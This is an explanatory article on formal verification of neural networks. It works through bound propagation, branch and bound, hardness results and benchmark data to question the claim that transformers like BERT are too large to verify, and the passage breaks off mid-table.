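# Formal verification of large transformer models: why verifiers reach only small networks

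## What a verifier proves, and the claim that transformers are out of reach

Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove mathematically that the network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Programs that attempt this are called neural network verifiers. Most work on them concerns image classifiers and control systems, and their strongest results are on networks that are small or simple by current standards. Transformers, the architecture behind BERT, GPT and nearly all current language systems, have proved much harder to verify. Researchers who want proofs about text have therefore often verified only a small classifier that reads the transformer's output. They say transformers are too large, with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), while verifiers can handle far fewer. Whether this explains the difficulty depends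 on what a verifier computes and which kind of size makes that computation hard.

### A filter that has to catch every phrasing

Suppose the operator of a chatbot wants it to admit to being a machine whenever a user asks. The law may also require this. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) cites a 2018 California bill that made it unlawful for a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. A simple safeguard is a filter, a classifier that reads each incoming message and flags the ones that ask "are you a robot?" in any form. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on preparing text problems for verifiers, requires 100% accuracy from such a filter, since a missed question can put the chatbot's designer in breach of the law.

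People usually judge a filter by testing it. Gros and colleagues assembled 6,800 messages, including some that only resemble identity questions, such as "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?", and trained several classifiers on them. The best, built on BERT, correctly labelled 95.5% of the held-out test messages. Its accuracy fell to 89.5% on 370 further messages, which 31 crowd workers wrote partly with instructions to be inventive. It missed "r u an machine", for example. The team also turned the grammar behind their dataset into a filter. Although that grammar covers more than 100,000 distinct strings, the filter caught only 47.6% of the identity questions among the new messages.

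An accuracy figure covers only the messages in the test set. Testing more messages raises confidence, but users will still phrase things in ways that no test set includes.

### The verification problem

A verifier treats the network as a mathematical function f that takes a vector of numbers x and returns a vector of numbers y. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the problem as follows. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, show that

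x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

X and Y together form the specification. The most common specification is robustness, where X contains every point close to one known input x₀. For example, X can be the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no coordinate of x differs from the matching coordinate of x₀ by more than ε. Y contains every output in which the correct class has a higher score than all the others.

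For the filter, x₀ could be the vector for "Are you a robot?", and f returns two scores, one for "asks about identity" and one for "does not ask". Let m(x) be the first score minus the second. The filter is right at x when m(x) is positive, so the specification holds exactly when m*, the smallest value of m over the whole region, is positive. Verification is then a minimisation problem, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind a leading verifier, sets it up this way.

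Finding m* exactly is hard. Xu and colleagues note in *Fast and Complete* (2020) that the problem is in general NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But a proof does not need the exact value, only a positive number that provably lies below m*. Suppose the true minimum is 0.4. A verifier that computes a lower bound of 0.1 has proved the property. A cruder verifier might compute −0.7 for the same network and region. That bound is consistent with a minimum on either side of zero, so the verifier has to answer "unknown" even though the filter is right everywhere in the region. The third possible verdict is a counterexample, a concrete x in the region at which m(x) is zero or negative. The next section explains how verifiers obtain their lower bounds, which is where most of the trouble with transformers arises.

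The annual competition for these tools gives a fair picture of what the verdicts are worth. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, define an instance as a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof earns 10 points and so does a valid counterexample. "Unknown", a crash and a timeout all earn nothing. A wrong verdict costs 150 points, enough to cancel fifteen right ones. When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. (Readers who open the competition files should know that they describe the failure, so that "unsatisfiable" means the property holds.)

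One specification covers one region. Nobody can write a formula for "every way of asking whether I am talking to a machine", so researchers working on the filter replace that set with many small regions, typically one around each known question, and report the percentage of regions that the verifier proves. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this percentage verifiability. A network can have high accuracy and low verifiability, or the reverse.

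### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adds the requirement that every counterexample be genuine. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict, either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Completeness is worthless without soundness, because a program could always give a verdict and often be wrong.

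Of the two properties, only soundness is essential, because without it there is no proof. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, samples points in the region, refines the extremes it finds and checks the resulting range. Its developer describes the positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, which makes the method a sophisticated form of testing. A method that is sound in theory can also be implemented incorrectly. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore supplies problems for testing verifiers, and some verifiers output a proof that a separate program can check.

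By contrast, many useful verifiers lack completeness, and even a complete verifier may take too long to be practical. Wang and colleagues ran complete verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property. Their own method ran out of time on 3% of the properties, and an older method, also complete in theory, ran out on 68%. Their completeness proof covers only networks whose sole nonlinear operation is the ReLU, max(0, z). Transformers contain several other nonlinear operations, so the proof does not apply to them as it stands.

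An adversarial attack searches the region for a counterexample, usually by moving from the starting point along the gradient that increases the network's error. If it finds one, the property is false. If it doesn't, the property may be true or the search may have been too weak. The share of images an attack fails to break is therefore an upper limit on the share for which the property holds, and the share a verifier proves is a lower limit. Wang and colleagues report both. On a small digit classifier with five layers of 100 units, the attack failed to break 84.2% of 1,000 test images. A fast, crude bounding method proved 16.0%. Their own verifier proved 69.9%, which left 14.3% of the images undecided. On a larger image classifier, the upper and lower limits were both 24.8%, so no images were left undecided.

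A test set shows how the filter handles particular messages, and an attack may find a message the filter misclassifies, but only a sound verifier can prove that a region contains no errors.

### The parts of a transformer classifier

A transformer cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. It adds information about each token's position and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts.

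The first part is attention, which moves information between tokens. From every token vector the layer computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it by three learned matrices. To update token i, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token j and divides by the square root of the key's length in coordinates. The result is a score sᵢⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

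aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

The output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight aᵢⱼ. In "are you a robot", the vector for "robot" can therefore include information from "are" and "you", which distinguishes the question from "do you like robots". A layer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

The second part is a feed-forward network, which works on each token vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (in BERT, the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After each of the two parts, the layer adds the part's input to its output and normalises the sum by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift.

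BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), has 12 of these layers and 110 million parameters. Each layer has 12 attention heads, and the token vectors have 768 entries, which the feed-forward networks widen to 3,072. For classification, BERT places a special token at the start of the sentence, and a small network called the classifier head reads that token's final vector and returns a score for each class.

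One can train the transformer and the head together, or train only the head and keep a pretrained transformer fixed as a "frozen encoder". Casadio and colleagues (2024) write the system as N∘E, where the encoder E turns a sentence into a vector and the head N turns the vector into class scores. The heads they verify have on the order of 10,000 parameters.

The verification problem has the same form for the whole classifier and for the head; only the function f and the location of the input region differ. For the whole classifier, the region surrounds the token embeddings at the bottom of the transformer, and the verifier has to follow it through every layer. The verifier doesn't have to analyze the encoder when it checks only the head, because the region then surrounds the finished sentence vector.

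*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why checking every possible message is impractical. The number of token sequences grows exponentially with their length, and a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten tokens. A region of vectors contains infinitely many points, but a verifier can reason about the few inequalities that describe it.

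### The scale argument

The 2023 *ANTONIO* paper gives a short version of the case for verifying only the head. Casadio and colleagues grant that verifying the encoder and the classifier together would be ideal, but say that current transformers are beyond the reach of current verifiers. They note that BERT-base has around 110 million trainable parameters and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has around 175 billion. Citing Wang and colleagues, they say that the best-performing verifier, α,β-CROWN, can handle only networks "in the range of a few hundred of thousand nodes". They conclude that verification efforts "will have to focus on the classifier that stands on top of the ...". Elsewhere in the paper, they add that the one earlier method they list for verifying transformers had gone no further than three layers.

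Spelled out, the argument rests on three premises:

1. The encoder is far larger than anything verifiers handle.
2. Size, in that sense, decides which networks can be verified.
3. The head is worth verifying by itself.

The conclusion needs all of these premises. If something other than size makes a network hard to verify, a large parameter count is weak evidence that a network can't be verified, and a small transformer might be as hard to verify as a large one. If a proof about the head is of little use, building a smaller encoder or accepting a weaker guarantee about the whole system could be just as good a response to an unverifiable encoder. Casadio and colleagues recognize part of this second problem. They warn that a region drawn mechanically around a sentence's vector will probably contain no other sentence's vector, and much of their paper is about drawing better regions.

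Others still see scale as the obstacle. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes sound verification of large language models as "generally considered infeasible due to model scale", and its own method addresses a different question, the probabilities of a model's responses to one given prompt. The paper also names an obstacle unrelated to scale. Ordinary verifiers assume a fixed function from input to output, but a language model that writes text draws each token at random from a distribution and feeds it back in as input. GPT-3 is therefore an awkward example in an argument about filters. The filter needs an encoder and a head, which together are a fixed function, so BERT is the relevant comparison.

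The comparison with BERT is also flawed because it compares parameters with nodes. A parameter is a learned number, such as one entry of a weight matrix. A node is a unit that computes a value when the network runs, usually by applying a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. The first matrix in one of BERT-base's feed-forward networks has 768 × 3,072 entries, about 2.4 million parameters, but feeds only 3,072 nodes for each token. A longer sentence uses the same parameters but adds a new set of nodes for every extra token. Dividing 110 million parameters by a few hundred thousand nodes therefore doesn't show that BERT is several hundred times too large.

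Casadio and colleagues (2024) write that α,β-CROWN can scale to convolutional networks of about 10⁷ parameters. BERT-base is about eleven times that size. Their estimate comes from image networks, which contain no attention, so it does not show that the same verifier could handle a transformer of ten million parameters.

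## How a verifier bounds a network's output

Verification methods differ mainly in how they treat a network's nonlinear units, because the operations between those units are only multiplications by fixed weights and additions. A network small enough to check by hand can show how each method works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

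h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The task is to prove that y is positive for every input in the square. This is true, since the smallest value of y is 0.5. The network reaches this value along the entire edge x₁ = 1, where h₁ = 1 + x₂ and h₂ = 1 − x₂ add up to 2.

### Exact encodings

One approach is to write the network as a set of constraints and use a general-purpose solver to search for a counterexample. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a mixture of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Here the constraints are the ranges of x₁ and x₂, the equations above, and y ≤ 0. If they have no solution, the property holds.

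The equations for z₁, z₂ and y are linear, but each ReLU has two cases: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Once the solver has picked a case for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, handles those efficiently. The example has four combinations of cases, which give y = 2.5 − 2x₁, 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ and 2.5. All four stay above zero inside the square, which proves the property.

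A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives as a reason why the plain encoding does not scale. Katz, Barrett and colleagues report in *Reluplex* (2017) that earlier dedicated tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their own algorithm first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the requirement that h equal max(0, z). It then repairs the ReLUs that violate this requirement, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs are not enough. The solver also derives bounds on its variables as it runs. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), these bounds often fix a ReLU in one case, which removes the need to split it. Katz and colleagues used the method to prove properties of prototype networks, each with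 300 ReLUs, for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Marabou, the SMT-based verifier that Casadio and colleagues ran on their classifier heads, was developed from this algorithm.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It gives each ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

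h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A solver that minimises y under these constraints returns 0.5, but it may have to search through exponentially many settings of the binary variables. To shorten the search, such solvers repeatedly solve an easier problem in which a can be any number from 0 to 1. Its answer is a lower bound on the true minimum. Faster verifiers use such bounds from the start.

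### Interval propagation

The fastest way to bound the output is to record only the smallest and largest value that each number in the network can take. In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2], and y is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The calculation takes little more time than running the network twice. The bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

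The bound is 2 below the true minimum because h₁ and h₂ cannot both reach 2 on the same input. h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and h₂ only at (1, −1). An interval does not record which inputs produce which values, so the calculation adds the two maxima anyway. In a deeper network, each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide, and the excess usually grows from layer to layer.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

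Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU returns z. If u is at most zero, it returns 0. In either case it is already linear over the region. Only an unstable unit, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper bound is the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph between z = l and z = u. The lower bound is a line through the origin whose slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, h = 0 and h = z, enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains this piece of the graph. The triangle's area is |l|·u/2, so tighter bounds on z shrink it quickly, and halving both l and u cuts the area to a quarter.

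Both units in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, which gives h ≤ z/2 + 1. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 1.

CROWN, the basic form of the method behind α,β-CROWN, works backwards from the output. Shi, Jin and colleagues, in *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, describe the procedure. At each layer the verifier holds a lower bound on the output, written as a linear function of that layer's values. It replaces a unit that has a positive coefficient with the unit's lower line and a unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line, so the expression remains a lower bound. In the example both coefficients are −1, and the upper lines apply:

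y ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − z₁/2 − z₂/2 = 0.5 − x₁.

The smallest value of 0.5 − x₁ on the square is −0.5. Both calculations start from the same ranges for z₁ and z₂, but this one gives a tighter bound than −1.5 because x₂ cancels before the verifier takes any worst case.

The last step is simple for any region of the form ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, because the minimum value of a linear function a·x + c over that region is a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|) + c, where d is the number of inputs. In the example, a = (−1, 0), x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 1 and c = 0.5.

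In a deeper network, the verifier needs l and u for every unit it relaxes before it can draw the lines. It finds them by the same procedure, treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output, so bounding the final output takes a series of backward passes. Loose early bounds make the later triangles larger, and Shi and colleagues note that this often makes the final bounds loose in deep networks.

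### Optimised slopes

The lower lines played no part in the bound on y from below, because both units entered with a minus sign. They do matter for the bound from above, which a verifier would need to prove, say, that y never exceeds 3. Backward substitution then gives

y ≤ 2.5 − α₁z₁ − α₂z₂.

The right-hand side is 2.5 − 2x₁ when both slopes are 1, so it can be as large as 4.5. When both are 0, it is 2.5, the true maximum. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit, so a fixed rule for setting it will sometimes give a looser bound than necessary.

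α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Complete*, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step in the direction that tightens the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without loss of soundness. In a deep network it also adjusts the slopes behind the intermediate values of l and u.

### The convex relaxation barrier

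In the example, no choice of slopes can raise the lower bound above −0.5. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs receive z = 1 and output 1, but each triangle allows any output between 1 and 1.5. If both units output 1.5, every inequality in both triangles holds and y = −0.5, even though the real network never produces this combination.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues studied this limit for methods, such as CROWN, that enclose each nonlinear unit separately in a convex region. None of these methods can improve on the bound obtained by using the tightest convex region for every unit, which for a ReLU is the triangle. They used linear programming to compute this best possible bound for image classifiers. A wide gap usually remained between the robustness they could prove with it and the robustness they could disprove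 with adversarial attacks.

The barrier therefore limits how much such methods can improve with better slopes or more computing time. It does not apply to verifiers that split the region into cases or relax several units together.

### Branch and bound

Splitting an unstable ReLU at zero produces two subproblems, and in each of them that ReLU is linear. The verifier bounds both. It discards a subproblem once its lower bound is positive and splits it again otherwise. In the example it might start with z₁:

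| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Lower bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | relaxed | 0.5 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ | relaxed | −0.5 | split z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ | z₂ | 0.5 | proved |

The search tree ends in three cases, called leaves. The worst bound among them is 0.5, the exact minimum. Full enumeration would have needed four cases, so the saving is small here, but in a large network a single successful bound can remove an enormous number of combinations.

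The choice of unit matters because each split can double the remaining work. Shi and colleagues take the subproblem with the worst bound and estimate how much splitting each candidate unit would improve it. Computing the improvement exactly would require a full backward pass for every candidate. Even with good choices, the tree can become huge, and Zhou, Chavez and colleagues identify this exponential growth in subproblems as the bottleneck in *Clip-and-Verify*.

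A split also adds a constraint on the inputs, but backward substitution as described so far does not use it, so the upper bound on y can get worse. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂ and the second outputs at least 0, so y ≤ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂). Over the whole square, the right-hand side can reach 4.5, compared with the bound of 2.5 before the split. It reaches 4.5 at (−1, −1), where z₁ = −2, so that point is not in the case z₁ ≥ 0.

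β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects for this. The quantity x₁ + x₂ cannot be negative in this case, so adding β(x₁ + x₂) with any β ≥ 0 leaves a valid upper bound:

y ≤ 2.5 − (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂).

With β = 1 the bound is 2.5 again. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to account for a constraint during optimisation. The verifier uses one multiplier for each split and optimises them together with the slopes.

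### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that the real network always satisfies but that some points in the relaxation violate. A useful one for the example is

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁.

The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ holds everywhere on the square, because h₁ + h₂ always equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, and none of these exceeds 1 + x₁ there. The earlier impossible combination, with x₁ = 1 and both units at 1.5, violates it because h₁ + h₂ is 3 and 1 + x₁ is 2. Adding this cut gives y ≥ 2.5 − (1 + x₁) = 1.5 − x₁, which is at least 0.5 on the square. This is the exact minimum, and the verifier finds it without splitting anything. The barrier does not apply because the inequality constrains both units at once.

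Finding good cuts in a large network is difficult. α,β-CROWN takes some from mixed-integer programming solvers and infers others from its own branch-and-bound search. It then gives each cut a multiplier, as it does for a split. Shi and colleagues point out that a split constraint can be seen as a kind of cutting plane.

Zhou and colleagues use bounds that fail to prove the property to shrink the input region. The first linear bound in the example, y ≥ 0.5 − x₁, doesn't prove the property over the whole square, but it implies that any counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.5. The verifier can therefore drop the rest of the square. In the remaining region, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−0.5, 2], the upper lines become h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and backward substitution gives y ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x₁, which is at least 0.1. This proves the property without a split. Zhou and colleagues report that this kind of clipping, used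 inside branch and bound, removed up to 96% of the subproblems on a benchmark of neural controllers.

### What α,β-CROWN combines, and when it is complete

α,β-CROWN takes its name from the slopes α and the multipliers β. According to its developers' description in the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with optimised slopes, branch and bound, and cutting planes. For smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, together with tight values of l and u.

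Results from the same competition roughly indicate how much the later stages contribute. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Some of that difference comes from tuning and from the range of networks each tool could process.

On ReLU networks, α,β-CROWN is complete in theory, meaning that its search must end in a proof or a counterexample, though this could take longer than a human lifetime. A network with n unstable units has at most 2ⁿ leaves, and in each leaf the network is linear. Splitting alone can still leave the bound too loose. In the leaf where z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0, for example, y equals 2.5 − 2x₁, which has a maximum of 4.5 over the whole square but only 2.5 inside the leaf. The best choice of multipliers gives the exact optimum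 in a fully split leaf, by the duality theorem of linear programming.

This argument depends on the ReLU being made of two straight pieces. A GELU or an exponential is still curved after a split, and so is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Shi and colleagues extended branch and bound to such operations. Their method usually divides a range into three parts and computes new linear bounds for each, and it can split at points other than zero. Splitting tightens the bounds, but no finite number of splits makes the network linear, so the completeness proof does not extend to standard transformers.

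### Worst-case hardness

Katz and colleagues showed that exact verification is NP-complete even for simple properties of ReLU networks, because such networks can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Solving 3-SAT means choosing true or false for each of v variables so that all c clauses, such as "p or q or not r", hold.

A network with one hidden layer can encode a 3-SAT formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "p or q or not r" fails only when p = q = 0 and r = 1, and for inputs of 0 and 1 the unit max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. If the network's output is 1 minus the sum of these clause units, it equals 1 only when every clause holds. Two more units per variable can force the inputs to be 0 or 1, since x − max(0, 2x − 1) is positive for every x strictly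 between them. A program that could verify every ReLU network quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The competition has a benchmark of similar networks, and Kaulen and colleagues give their size as c + 2v hidden units for c clauses and v variables.

Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can verify all ReLU networks exactly unless P = NP, which is an open question. Even if P ≠ NP, exact verification might not require exponential time, because some running times grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

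NP-hardness also doesn't establish that any particular trained network is hard to verify. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which give 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable combinations of cases. Yet in the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of less than two minutes per instance. Four tools solved all 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

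Other trained networks are hard to verify in practice. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties. The difficulty depends largely on how many units are unstable in the region and how tightly the verifier can bound them. Another benchmark in the competition uses ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

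NP-hardness is weak evidence that verifiers cannot handle BERT, because the theorem applies to ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, and verifiers handle many of those easily.

### Rounding

The bounds in this section assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer.

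The example shows how this can affect a verdict. If the constant is 2 instead of 2.5, the true minimum of y is exactly 0, so the claim that y is positive is false. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 × 2⁻²⁶ (about 0.00000004) give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1 − 2⁻²⁴ after rounding. Two machines can then follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic and get different values of y. A machine that adds h₁ and h₂ first rounds the sum to 2 and gets y = 0, a counterexample. One that subtracts h₁ from 2 and then subtracts h₂ gets y = 2⁻²⁴, which is positive.

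Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2025 competition ran into this problem when some counterexamples violated the specification on the machine that found them but not on the different hardware used to replay them. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier years. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. Accepting more counterexamples turns more verdicts of "the property holds" into errors. With the tolerance, the number of wrong results in the main track rose from 7 to 58, excluding those from SobolBox, whose positive verdicts are unsound by design.

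A tolerance that loosens the specification can also make two correct tools disagree, because one may prove the original property while another finds a valid counterexample to the looser one. For 2026, the organisers therefore required each counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. Counterexamples whose outputs missed the specification by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earned points, but no longer counted as evidence against a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle which answer is right in borderline cases, because the reference run is also subject to rounding error.

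The verifier's own calculations are also rounded. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, so a bound that comes out barely positive might really be negative. A verifier can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers state that their tool, which came third in 2026, is sound in floating point when it runs on a CPU rather than a GPU. Careful rounding makes a proof about the ideal network reliable, but a proof about the deployed network must also allow for that network's own rounding errors. In a network with two ReLUs, a margin of 0.5 is easily large enough to cover these errors, but a margin of 10⁻⁷ may not be.

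## What counts as size: parameters, nonlinear units, perturbed inputs and memory

The scale argument compares networks by their number of parameters. This number matters less to a verifier than it might seem, because multiplying by a fixed weight does not loosen a linear bound. In the worked example, the bounds became loose only at the ReLUs. There are at least five ways to measure a network for this purpose:

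- The number of parameters determines how much memory the weights need.
- The number of nonlinear units is an upper limit on how many relaxations a verifier may need.
- The number of unstable units depends on the input region as well as on the network.
- Depth is the number of nonlinear steps that follow one another. The looseness of the bounds can grow exponentially with it. If every step multiplied the excess by 1.5, twelve steps would multiply it by about 130.
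- The number of perturbed inputs is the number of input coordinates that the specification allows to vary. Their range matters too, since a wider range makes more units unstable and each relaxation looser.

These measures can differ greatly for a single network. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs. Its first layer is convolutional and applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so 1,792 parameters feed 3.2 million ReLUs. A later layer that connects every input to every output has 103 million parameters and feeds only 4,096 ReLUs.

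Most of those ReLUs may not matter for a given specification. Suppose only one pixel can vary. Each unit in the first layer reads a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so the pixel can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million units there (nine positions for each of 64 filters). Its influence spreads in later layers, but it can reach at most about 419,000 units across all layers, or 3% of the total. Every other unit has the same value throughout the region, so the verifier can treat it as a constant. If every pixel can vary, all 13.6 million units may vary too, and the number of unstable ones depends largely on how much the pixels can change.

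### Large networks that verifiers handle

The annual competition includes networks with from about 100 parameters to 138 million parameters. The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN settled, by proof or counterexample, on some of the benchmarks. The 2025 results come from Kaulen and colleagues and the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
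|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| MetaRoom image classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
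| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

VGG-16 has more parameters than BERT-base, which has 110 million. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties tested on VGG-16 and found a counterexample to the other, while nnenum settled 15 and PyRAT 14. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. The first premise of the scale argument is therefore false if size means parameters. Casadio and colleagues' 2024 estimate that α,β-CROWN can handle about 10⁷ parameters is also too low, by a factor of more than ten.

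The result is less informative about how robust VGG-16 is. The specifications let anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each) change, but the benchmark's description does not give the number of values that change in each instance or how far they can move. A property that covers one pixel, or a tiny change to all of them, may leave only a small part of the network unstable. The same tools could fail on the same network if the input region were larger.

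The lattice networks are easier to verify than their size suggests, for two reasons. First, they have only two inputs, each between −2 and 2, so a verifier can cut the input square into small squares and bound the output on each. Halving each side ten times gives about a million squares, which a GPU can handle. With 3,072 inputs, halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, boxes. Second, many of the weights are zero. A lattice network consists of several separate paths, and the benchmark's author combined these into one fully connected network because many tools accept only that form. This increases the parameter count without making the function more complicated.

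The image generators have a similar advantage. Some have 68 million parameters and produce images of 64 × 64 pixels, but each starts from only five numbers: a distance to a vehicle and four values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance. Although thousands of pixels vary, they all depend on the same five inputs.

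MetaRoom shows how the range of the perturbation affects verification. All 5,376 pixel values can vary, more than in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and the largest network has about twice as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-100 one. But the pixels vary only as a camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by amounts such as 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 instances in each year.

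### Small networks that are hard

The ResNets are image classifiers with 17 to 19 convolutional layers and less than 3% of VGG-16's parameters, but α,β-CROWN still left 71 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances undecided in 2025 and 40 in 2026. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances undecided in each year.

These shares do not measure difficulty on a common scale. The α,β-CROWN team proposed all three of these benchmarks and removed most or all of the instances that a basic CROWN calculation could prove, so that the rest would be a useful challenge. The description of the VGG-16 benchmark includes no such filter. Some of the instances also change from year to year, which could explain part of the improvement on CIFAR-100. The table shows that verifiers can handle some very large networks and struggle with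 some small ones, but it can't show why.

A comparison between networks with the same architecture comes closer. The six provably robust classifiers from the timeout test in the previous section include four CIFAR-10 networks, trained to withstand changes of either 2/255 or 8/255 in each colour value. Ladner and colleagues list these timeouts for them, out of 10,000 properties each:

| Network | Trained and tested at 2/255 | Trained and tested at 8/255 |
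|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 658 | 134 |
| Wide | 1,433 | 132 |

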